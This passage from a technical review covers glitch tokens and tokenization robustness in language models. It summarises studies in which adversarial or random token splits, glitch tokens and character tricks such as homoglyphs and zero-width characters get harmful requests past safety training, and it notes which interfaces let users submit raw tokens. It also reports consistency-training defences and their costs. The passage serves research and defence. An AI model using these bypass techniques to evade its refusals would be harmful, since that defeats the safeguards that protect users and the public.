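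GPT-4 had a newer vocabulary but the same kind of fault. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reported that the model read that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token, which probably comes from the username davidjl123. That user had posted 163,477 times in a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards.

### How a token stays untrained

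Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often using different text for each. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace glitch tokens to this mismatch. Byte-pair encoding makes a token out of any string that is frequent enough, such as a username with 163,477 posts on a counting forum. If the developer then leaves that forum out of the model's training text, perhaps because lists of numbers teach a model little, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears in training.

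The consequences differ between the two ends of the model. On the input side, training adjusts a token's row in the embedding table only when that token appears in the text. A token that never appears keeps its random starting vector. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and in that case the vector after *T* steps is

*e*(*T*) = (1 − *ηλ*)^*T* × *e*(0)

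where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of the decay. If *ηλ* is 0.00001, for example, the vector has shrunk to about 37% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Either way, it carries no information about the string. When a user types the string, the rest of the network receives something close to noise in place of a word.

On the output side, the model scores each token by multiplying the token's output vector *u* with its own current internal state *h*. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the vector by

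−*η*(*p* − *y*)*h*

where *p* is the probability the model gave the token, and *y* is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never appears, *y* is always 0, so every step pushes its score down. The model therefore can't recognise the token when it reads it, and has also learned never to write it. This explains why such a simple task as repetition fails.

Byte-pair encoding itself also creates rarely used tokens, because the pieces it merges into longer tokens stay in the vocabulary. The list of glitch tokens in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, includes "Nitrome", " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". Because " TheNitromeFan" is a token, the tokenizer uses " TheNitrome" only when "Fan" doesn't follow, which may almost never happen.

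Tokens called "untrained" have often had a little training. Another commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that ChatGPT sometimes mistook the usernames for numbers, which would make sense if the few mentions left in the training text came from people counting.

Later training doesn't necessarily fix these faults. According to EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, several of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models responded to these tokens much as their base models did, closely enough to identify the base model behind each one.

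### How researchers find glitch tokens

The obvious way to find faulty tokens is to ask the model to repeat every token in its vocabulary. A large vocabulary would require hundreds of thousands of requests, so most methods narrow down the candidates first.

Land and Bartolo treat a token as suspect if its input vector is unusually short or its output vector resembles those of tokens known to be unused. They then check whether the model can repeat the token. They found that faulty tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary.

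Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, carried out the first large survey. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which together use three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 entries. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and the token was classed as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They sorted the 7,895 glitch tokens they found into five types by appearance, such as words run together or strings of punctuation. They also sorted the models' reactions into five types, of which misspellings and random characters were the most common.

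Glitch tokens tend to have similar vectors, so the detection tool GlitchHunter links tokens whose vectors are close together and tests the suspicious clusters. It needed 73% fewer requests than an exhaustive search. In the best case, nearly every token it flagged was a real glitch token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, recorded the internal activity that a small labelled sample of tokens produced in the network, and used it to train a simple classifier to tell glitch tokens from normal ones. In Llama 2, the two groups differed most in the later layers, so the disturbance seems to grow as it passes through the network.

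*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for the tokens that leave a model most uncertain about what comes next. It chooses which tokens to try using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter this uncertainty. The advantage is that the method doesn't assume faulty vectors look alike in every model.

All of these shortcuts require access to the model's weights or internal activity, so outsiders testing a closed model have to guess candidate strings and try them.

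### Glitch tokens in recent models

In the fullest count for recent models, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models on repetition, spelling and length. Between 12% and 20% of the entries failed at least one test.

Land and Bartolo put the figure at 1% or less, but the definition here is far broader, so the higher figure doesn't mean that vocabularies have become much worse since then. A model that can't count the letters in a token may simply be bad at counting letters. If failure to repeat a token is the only criterion, the total for the ten models falls from 265,098 to 146,079, or about 8% of all entries. That is still much higher than 1%, presumably because a model can also make mistakes when copying a token it has seen often enough, for instance by dropping a space.

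Seven of the ten models belong to families that share a vocabulary:

| Vocabulary | Model | Failed repetition | Failed any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (128,256 entries) | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 15,878 |
| Gemma 4 (262,144 entries) | Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 48,287 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 36,045 |
| Qwen (248,320 entries) | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 18,444 | 35,261 |
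| | Qwen3.6 27B | 17,377 | 31,040 |
| | Qwen3.8 27B | 16,884 | 29,451 |

The larger Llama model had 28% fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one by the broad definition, but only 14% fewer by repetition. For Gemma, the differences were 25% and 7%. Larger models are better at spelling and counting, so much of the difference in the last column probably reflects general ability. Repetition failures depend more on the vocabulary and training text, which models in the same family largely share.

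Evidence on other recent models is more anecdotal. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, linked to an exploration of those two models in which " Nameeee" came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression. For the newest commercial models, Tang and colleagues cite online posts, which are weak evidence. The post about GPT-6 is a user's bug report of an endless repetition loop, which could have many causes.

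*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that if a user sends Claude Opus 5 only "see the below" and a dash, the model often invents the missing text and treats it as the user's own. Hruss thinks the model is completing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. Every word in the prompt is common, so there is no reason to suspect a faulty token.

### Repair

A glitch token's characters can nearly always be spelled with other tokens, so one possible fix is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, which makes the tokenizer leave its parts separate. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token but also a step in forming "Infrastructure". Without the rule,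 the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on that word too.

GlitchPatch therefore leaves the tokenizer unchanged and edits its output. For each glitch token, it searches for ways to spell the same characters with normal tokens, tries up to eight promising ones on the model, and stores the best in a table if it passes further checks. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the software retokenizes that one token by replacing it with the stored sequence. "Infrastructure" keeps its own token because the replacement happens only after the tokenizer has finished merging.

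Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. On the same models, GlitchProber, which corrects the model's internal activity, repaired 25%, and GlitchEdit, which edits the tokens' embedding vectors, repaired 58%. Adding a small trained component to the network repaired 71%. GlitchPatch cannot repair tokens that have no alternative spelling, such as single bytes and some other short units, which make up about 5% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8.

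The search optimised for repetition, spelling and counting, and the final test measured the same three skills with different wording, so 85% probably overstates the general benefit. The gain was smaller on other tasks. Five models had to answer questions about a named thing, copy a sentence or complete code, each time with a glitch token in the name, sentence or code, and their average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%.

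### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

The best-documented harm is that the model misreads what the user wrote. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered correctly when there was a space after "The", but without the space the text contained the token "TheNitrome", and its answer was about curry. In a newer example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Such mistakes could matter when the string is a product name or a variable in a program.

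Glitch tokens are also rare in ordinary text. Even by the broad definition, only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. GlitchPatch altered the input in 489 cases across the ten models, and the result changed in seven, improving in five and worsening in two. The repair would barely change a benchmark average, so the average is a poor way to find out whether a model has glitch tokens.

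The evidence that glitch tokens make a model unsafe is weaker than the evidence that they make it malfunction. The boldest claim comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. They report that glitch tokens "readily bypass safety mechanisms", and that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. They disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

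The 96% figure probably doesn't describe a typical glitch token. For GlitchPatch, the researchers later put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 31% of Mistral 7B's answers unsafe, 22% of Qwen3.8 27B's and 17% of Llama 3.1 70B's, an average of 23.4%. The earlier figure may come from tokens or prompts that the researchers selected because they worked.

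Even the 23% is hard to interpret, because the experiment had no version of the requests without a glitch token, and some of these models might have answered many of the requests anyway. The repair provides a partial control. GlitchPatch changes the tokens but not the text of the request, and it brought the rate down to 6.1%, so tokenization did affect the rate. To show that untrained vectors are responsible, the researchers would also have to split some ordinary tokens in the same requests and see whether that changes the rate.

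The other repair methods give some reason to doubt that the unsafe answers come directly from the failures that the tests detect. On these three models, GlitchEdit repaired about 60% of the glitch tokens and left 8.8% of answers unsafe. The method that adds a trained component repaired 73% but left 15.6% unsafe. If those failures directly caused the unsafe answers, the method that repaired more tokens should have left fewer of them.

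*One Bad Token* also reports that the effect transfers between models with different tokenizers, and to moderation systems. That would matter to anyone replacing a tokenizer, but it fits poorly with the usual explanation, because in another vocabulary the same string will usually be several ordinary tokens, each with a well-trained vector. If the string still gets past the safety training, the effect must have another cause, perhaps just the presence of a strange string in the request. Misspellings and odd characters can affect a model even without a faulty token.

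Glitch tokens are therefore a proven cause of garbled and wrong answers, and a plausible but poorly isolated cause of unsafe ones.

### What an old list says about a new vocabulary

A list of faulty tokens made for one model is only a rough guide to another, even when the two share a vocabulary, because the training text determines which of the vocabulary's tokens are faulty. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 faulty tokens in GPT-2 but 200 in GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary but different training text. GPT-NeoX had 10, while OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX, had 178.

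Faults can also pass from one developer to another. Land and Bartolo found that Llama 3 and Qwen inherited faulty tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary, because Meta and Alibaba had built their own vocabularies by extending it. A new tokenizer that keeps many of the old entries can therefore keep their faults, unless the new training text contains those strings.

Faults can also disappear between versions. The tokens that made Claude 2.1 malfunction had no such effect in Claude 3. Anthropic might have changed the vocabulary or trained the same tokens better, and the result alone doesn't show which.

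GPT-4o is the clearest case of a new vocabulary with new faults. Land and Bartolo found that some of its new Chinese tokens were advertising phrases. Spam pages repeat the same phrase many times, so byte-pair encoding will merge it into a single token unless someone removes those pages first. If a developer then cleans the model's training text more thoroughly than the text used to build the vocabulary, the phrase becomes a glitch token in the same way as a Reddit username.

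A list of faulty tokens made for GPT-4 could not have included these, because they weren't in its vocabulary. They may still exist in current models, since GPT-6 appears to have kept GPT-4o's vocabulary. Whether they still cause errors depends on what OpenAI has trained its models on since then.

An old list is therefore almost no help in identifying which tokens are faulty in a wholly new vocabulary, though it does show what kinds of string to suspect, such as usernames, spam and fragments of longer tokens. Testing a model with the old list can also be misleading. garak's test prompts a model to repeat strings from a fixed list that includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", and its documentation describes them as strings that models with the matching tokenizer are unlikely to reproduce. A model with a different tokenizer receives most of them as ordinary tokens, so it will probably copy them without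 difficulty and pass the test, even if its own vocabulary contains hundreds of glitch tokens.

A repair such as GlitchPatch also has to be redone for a new vocabulary, because its table consists of token numbers, which would then refer to other strings. Tang and colleagues say that developers must rebuild the table whenever the tokenizer or the weights change. This took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors for the models they studied, so the computation is no great obstacle for a developer. Outsiders can't list the vocabulary of a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.7, and no published scan of it appears to exist.

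## Does safety training hold when the same text is split into different tokens?

Most requests contain no glitch token, but nearly every request can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a model's training normally covers only one of those splits. Researchers can test how much the split matters by retokenizing a request, which changes its tokens but not its characters.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" as an example. With a vocabulary of the 26 letters and the tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", the word has nine valid splits. The canonical split is the single token "revolution", and the other eight range from "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" to ten separate letters. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so even a one-sentence request has far too many to test them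 all.

### Models mostly understand unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models the questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens in unusual ways. In one test they split it at random into smaller tokens than usual, and in another they split it into single characters. The table shows the percentage of its normal performance that each model kept.

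| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models had not trained on such splits, so these figures are surprisingly high. Performance generally fell as the splits became finer and moved further from the canonical one. Results also varied widely around the averages. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 1.8 points and OLMo's by 37.4.

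An unusual split can even improve a model's performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do when they write large numbers, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Some of this tolerance develops early in training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and compared the model's internal state after a canonical prompt with its state after a retokenized one. In all but the final layer, the difference shrank as training went on but never disappeared.

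However, pretraining alone doesn't produce a model that responds well to such prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that pretrained models answered them with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". These models did recognise the words. Llama 3.1's pretrained version could repeat 90.8% of retokenized words correctly, about as many as the chat version, but neither version could reliably tell a retokenized word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues think that both versions process the prompt as if it were full of spelling mistakes, and that the pretrained model imitates the mistakes while the chat model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes.

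A model can understand a prompt and still respond wrongly. Its understanding comes largely from pretraining, while its response depends more on later training, which usually includes safety training.

### Refusals are more fragile

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that some ways of splitting a harmful request into tokens make safety-trained models less likely to refuse it. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it.

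An input can be treated as having two parts, the text and the tokens. Most attempts to get past safety training change the text, for instance by adding a fictional frame, and the tokenizer then splits the new text in the canonical way. Retokenization keeps the text and changes how it is split. The request still means the same thing, so a model that refuses it in one split ought to refuse it in all of them.

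The main model tested was the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, on 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. It gave no unsafe answers when the requests had their canonical tokenization, the split the tokenizer normally produces. With splits chosen to weaken refusals, it gave unsafe answers to 40.0% of the requests. Even random splits, when fine enough, led to unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts. The model's ability to follow instructions evidently extends to these inputs better than its safety training does.

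The 40% figure probably overstates the rate of harmful answers. Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers, and when Wolf and colleagues labelled 56 that it had called unsafe, only 39 were harmful. The others were mostly off-topic or refusals. If the same proportion held here, the true rate would be about 28%. A second automatic judge also gave lower rates throughout.

The rate was 56.5% in an earlier version of the experiment, whose evaluation code omitted a line break from the chat template and generated answers without opening the assistant's turn. Correcting these errors lowered the rate to 40.0% with the same model and requests. Small template errors can therefore change a safety result more than many real changes to a model would.

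It is also hard to predict which splits will matter, and a model that handles retokenization well on average can still fail badly on particular splits. Wolf and colleagues tested 526 single splits in 20 harmless sentences on the pretrained version of OLMo-2-7B and measured how each split changed the probability of the expected continuation. The typical split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the expected continuation about 56 times less likely.

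### The missing refusal signal

To find out what goes wrong inside the model, Wolf and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. They trained one probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and another to sort harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud or weapons. They trained both only on canonical prompts, using the model's state at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to answer. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 63 harmful prompts they had not used in training.

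| How the prompt was split | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| At random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| To weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

The random splits added as many tokens to each prompt as the adversarial ones did, so the last two rows differ only in which splits were used. Random splitting damaged both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The adversarial splits, chosen to weaken refusals, damaged the refusal signal much more, and the probe classified 68% of the harmful prompts as harmless. The topic signal was about as strong as with random splits; the 1.6-point difference is a single prompt. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. If the adversarial splits had only garbled the requests, the topic should also have become harder to identify.

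A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried to restore the signal. They took the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, and added it to the model's activity while it answered the 80 retokenized requests that had drawn unsafe answers. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. When they added a random change of the same size instead, 92.5% were unsafe. Apparently the refusal mechanism was intact, but the unusual split had kept it from activating.

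This is good evidence about the cause, but the addition isn't a remedy, because it made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. Wolf and colleagues ran the probes on only one model, so other models might fail differently.

### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues propose a remedy called consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to every split of a prompt as it already responds to the canonical one. It needs no examples of correct refusals, because the target is the model's own response to the canonical split.

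They start with two copies of the model and freeze one of them. The frozen copy receives the canonical prompt and writes an answer. The other copy, the student, receives the same prompt in a different split, followed by that answer. At each position in the answer, both copies assign a probability to every token that could come next, and training penalises the student for differing from the frozen copy:

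*d* = sum over positions and tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the frozen copy's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. The quantity *d*, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two copies agree. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the split causes the student to give them 0.5 each. Then *d* = 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37, and training pushes the student back towards refusing.

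For each prompt, Wolf and colleagues drew eight random splits and kept the two on which the student differed most. They minimised

loss = (*d*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ 3

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ belong to those two splits and *d*₀ belongs to the canonical one. Including *d*₀ discourages the student from drifting away from its normal behaviour on ordinary prompts.

In principle, this training doesn't conflict with what the model has already learned. The right answer to a prompt depends on its text, and splitting that text differently neither adds nor removes information about the answer. The best possible predictions and the lowest loss a model could reach therefore stay the same. Wolf and colleagues prove this formally.

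The same isn't true if the developer also splits the answer at random. Suppose the next word is certain to be "safe", but it appears in the training data half the time as one token and half the time as "sa" and "fe". Even a perfect model can't predict which split is coming, so it has one bit of loss on that word. A model trained this way also learns to write unusual splits. In one such model from Wolf and colleagues, 42% of the tokens it wrote departed from the canonical tokenization, compared with less than 0.1% when they split only the prompts.

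### Results on OLMo-2-7B

The training set had roughly two harmful requests for every five harmless instructions. The table shows how often adversarial splits succeeded after training. Wolf and colleagues searched for new splits against each model, so these rates measure more than resistance to the splits that worked on the original. The last column shows how often the models refused 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

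| Training | Attack success rate | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| On the model's own answers, canonical splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Consistency (KL), harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Consistency (KL), harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency of internal states, harmful and harmless prompts | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The internal-state version compares the two copies' activity at the end of the prompt instead of their predictions. On the mixed prompts, both versions nearly eliminated the attack without making the model noticeably less willing to answer safe questions. The refusal signal also returned, with the original probe identifying 92.1% of the attacked prompts as harmful after KL training and 98.4% after the internal-state version.

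Training on harmless prompts alone barely helped. It removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's internal states for the canonical and retokenized versions of a harmful request, but the probe still classified only 33.3% of the attacked prompts as harmful. Learning to handle unusual splits in general evidently doesn't teach the model to refuse, so it has to be trained on requests that it should refuse.

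How finely the text was split also mattered. The random splits in the main experiment made prompts 3.6 times as long in tokens on average. When Wolf and colleagues trained with milder splits, which made prompts only 1.28 times as long, the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

More splits can't replace more prompts, at least for the KL version. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, Wolf and colleagues used an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each. The attack success rate was 20.6%, compared with 2.2% for the full set of prompts. With an eighth of the prompts and no extra splits, it was 6.0%, so the extra splits seem to have raised the rate.

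### Costs and effects on other attacks

A short training run may harm a model's abilities even if the optimum is unchanged. Wolf and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following exact instructions). They also tried a different kind of attack, which appends a string of text to the request without changing the request itself. All figures are percentages.

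| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Appended-text attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, original | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| After KL training | 55.8 | 79.0 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| After internal-state training | 55.5 | 77.6 | 55.8 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 41.0 |
| After KL training | 55.1 | 68.4 | 47.7 | 22.5 |
| After internal-state training | 28.2 | 73.5 | 50.4 | 17.0 |
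| Gemma-3-4B, original | 53.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 46.5 |
| After KL training | 42.8 | 65.3 | 50.3 | 73.5 |
| After internal-state training | 43.7 | 20.4 | 29.0 | 24.5 |

OLMo's losses after KL training are modest, and retokenization may not be the main reason for them. The control model trained on its own answers with canonical splits lost more on GSM8K and IFEval, though less on MMLU. The two smaller models lost far more than OLMo. Llama's MMLU score after internal-state training is close to chance on a four-choice test, and Gemma lost most of its mathematical ability.

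Protection against unusual splits didn't reliably extend to the appended text. KL training made Llama more resistant to it but made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable. The internal-state version reduced the attack's success on all three models, but the reduction overstates Gemma's safety. Gemma replied with degenerate text, such as one token repeated, in 41% of cases, and Wolf and colleagues don't count such replies as successful attacks. The protection did carry over to random misspellings, at least on OLMo.

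Consistency training can therefore repair the weakness, but this version isn't ready for a commercial model. More varied data and a longer training run might prevent much of the damage.

### Random splits during ordinary training

Steger and colleagues took a simpler approach to the same weakness. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, splitting the text into tokens at random. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with the correct answers as targets and no frozen copy of the model.

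After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly in their canonical tokenization, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points on random splits. Fine-tuning with random splits nearly eliminated this drop without reducing accuracy on the canonical tokenization. One model trained this way scored 96.2% on canonical questions and 0.6 points lower on random splits.

The difference was larger for splits chosen to cause mistakes. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% for the best model trained with random splits. Models trained with StochasTok, an existing method that favours some splits and can never produce others, were less robust to the chosen splits than models whose training splits were drawn evenly.

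Random splits helped less at other stages. Using them only in pretraining gave a small model mild protection. Putting ten retokenized examples in the prompt, without any training, also helped a little.

These results concern question answering, and the split is especially likely to matter for questions about letters. Steger and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and Wolf and colleagues' experiment with harmless prompts suggests that tolerance learned on such questions wouldn't protect refusals by itself. Still, both studies found that fine-tuning on canonical text alone leaves a weakness that a developer can greatly reduce by varying the splits.

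### Who can choose the tokens?

A person typing into a chat window can't choose how the text is split, because the provider's software runs the tokenizer, which always produces the canonical tokenization. The user can change the tokens only by changing the text, for example by misspelling a word.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it any sequence of tokens. But they can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so unusual splits add little to what they could already do.

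Some commercial interfaces accept tokens directly. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create completion* describes an interface whose prompt can be text or a list of token numbers. The page lists only three models, all of them old. OpenAI last updated the interface in July 2023, has labelled it "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models on it. Its replacement takes a list of messages.

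Companies that host open-weight models for others are a more current concern. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* describes an interface that accepts an already tokenized prompt. A customer of such a service may be able to choose the tokens without being able to alter the model. Wolf and colleagues point out that such a person wouldn't need to see the model's probabilities either, because random splits sometimes work. A host could prevent this by turning submitted tokens back into text and tokenizing it again, but that would remove the benefit for customers who have good reasons to send tokens. Safeguards outside the model, such as guard classifiers, may also stop some of these requests.

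Retokenization isn't much of a practical threat to Claude or ChatGPT as most people use them. It is mainly useful as an experiment that shows what safety training has and hasn't taught a model.

### Does this mean a new tokenizer weakens safety?

These results do not imply that a new model version will refuse less, even if its new tokenizer splits almost every request differently. The experiments showed that different splits can weaken refusals, but they used splits that the models had hardly ever seen in training. A version trained with a new tokenizer has seen that tokenizer's splits throughout training.

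In the earlier toy example, the second tokenizer's split of "safest" would be unfamiliar to a model trained with the first. But it is the canonical tokenization for a model trained with the second tokenizer, and that model's safety training would use it too. Nothing in Wolf and colleagues' results suggests that such a model would be less safe. They show that the effect of safety training can depend on how text is split, so it is important that the training uses the same splits that users' requests will produce.

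The size of the effect doesn't carry over to new tokenizers either, because the 40.0% comes from splits selected to cause failure, and developers don't choose tokenizers that way. Most of these splits were probably also much finer than a typical new tokenizer would produce. Anthropic estimates that its new tokenizer produces up to about 1.35 times as many tokens, whereas the random splits that gave good protection in training produced 3.6 times as many.

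The inference is stronger when a developer changes the vocabulary of a finished model. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, point out that unusual splits then arise without any attacker. If a developer removes the token "probable" to save space, for instance, the model will receive "prob" and "able" wherever the word appears, just as it would in a retokenization experiment. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three chat models on random splits in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B. They measured ordinary tasks, so the effect of a vocabulary change on refusals remains unknown.

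Developers normally train a model further after changing its vocabulary, and the training text may determine whether its refusals recover. When Wolf and colleagues trained their model on harmless prompts alone, it became much better at treating different splits alike but hardly any better at refusing. A model trained only on ordinary text after a tokenizer transplant might similarly recover its benchmark scores but not its refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their chat models only on ordinary text after adding tokens, but they didn't measure refusals. The comparison isn't exact, because a transplant also introduces new tokens with new vectors, but it is a good reason to include harmful requests in the later training.

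If a new version is less robust to unusual splits than the old one, evaluators can't assume that the tokenizer is the cause. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on a common set of harmless instructions and answers, keeping its tokenizer unchanged and every prompt in its canonical tokenization, and the success rate of adversarial splits rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. A standard refusal test would probably miss such a change, because it uses only canonical tokenization, under which the original model gave no unsafe answers.

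## How do misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters affect safety behaviour?

Anyone who can type a request can change its characters. Unlike retokenization, this changes the text itself, so a badly misspelled request may be ambiguous even to a human reader. The tokenizer then splits the new text in the canonical way, which often turns one familiar word into several short tokens.

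Such changes also happen by accident. People make typing errors, and text copied from web pages can bring odd characters with it.

### One word in five versions

The first toy tokenizer from earlier has the tokens "sa", "fe" and "safe" as well as the 26 letters. Suppose it also splits any other character into single bytes. A second tokenizer has the same vocabulary but normalizes the text first, converting decorative letters to plain ones and deleting invisible characters.

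| Text | Tokens without normalization | Tokens with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | "safe" | "safe" |
| "saef", a typing error | "sa", "e", "f" | "sa", "e", "f" |
| "safe" with a Cyrillic "a" | "s", two bytes, "fe" | "s", two bytes, "fe" |
| "safe" with a zero-width space in the middle | "sa", three bytes, "fe" | "safe" |
| "ｓａｆｅ" in full-width letters | twelve bytes | "safe" |

The versions with the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space look just like "safe" on a screen.

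Normalization doesn't correct the typing error, because it works on single characters, not whole words. It also leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged. *Data interference* (2025) explains that such look-alikes, called homoglyphs, have different numbers in Unicode and count as different characters. Converting every Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one would damage Russian text. A standard form of normalization called NFKC does convert full-width letters to ordinary ones, because Unicode treats them as compatible. Some tokenizers also delete invisible characters in a separate step.

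Few real tokenizers do much Unicode normalization. Of the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues compared in TokSuite, only XGLM's applies NFKC. Three others use milder forms, which deal mainly with accents, and ten do no normalization at all.

Typing errors split words into more tokens in real vocabularies too. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer encodes "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5's byte-level tokenizer produces the same six tokens for both spellings, with only the last two swapped.

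### Effects on accuracy

The TokSuite models differ almost only in their tokenizers, so comparing them gives the best estimate of the tokenizer's effect. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for some of these models. "Noise" covers typing errors, missing letters or spaces, scanning errors and similar damage.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled Unicode text, English |
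|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Styled text, such as circled, script or full-width letters, caused a larger drop than any other kind of alteration. The XGLM version avoided most of that drop because NFKC had already turned the letters into plain ones. But NFKC can't convert every style, and on a second set of alterations, which included upside-down text and letters with added accents, the XGLM version had the largest average drop, 0.53 against a mean of 0.45.

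Look-alike letters lowered accuracy less, by 0.11 on average. The drop was only 0.03 with XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC normalization, but it was also 0.03 with Phi-3's, which doesn't normalize, so NFKC probably isn't the reason. Zero-width characters lowered accuracy by 0.24 in Farsi and not at all in Chinese. Farsi spelling uses invisible characters to control how letters join, so a stray one can do more harm there.

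A larger model handles noise better, but not styled text. In TokSuite's experiment with one tokenizer and three model sizes, the drop on English noise shrank from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.09 at seven billion, while the drop on styled text went from 0.57 to 0.60. Released models show a similar contrast. Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.01 on English noise, compared with 0.16 for the TokSuite model that uses its tokenizer, but it still lost 0.34 on styled text. Enough ordinary training seems to teach a model to read typing errors but not styled text such as circled letters, presumably because typing errors are much more common on web pages.

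### The price of each remedy

Normalization discards information. NFKC turns "m²" into "m2", so a model with XGLM's tokenizer receives the same tokens for both and can't output "²". That would be a serious defect in an assistant used for mathematics, and it may be one reason so few developers choose NFKC.

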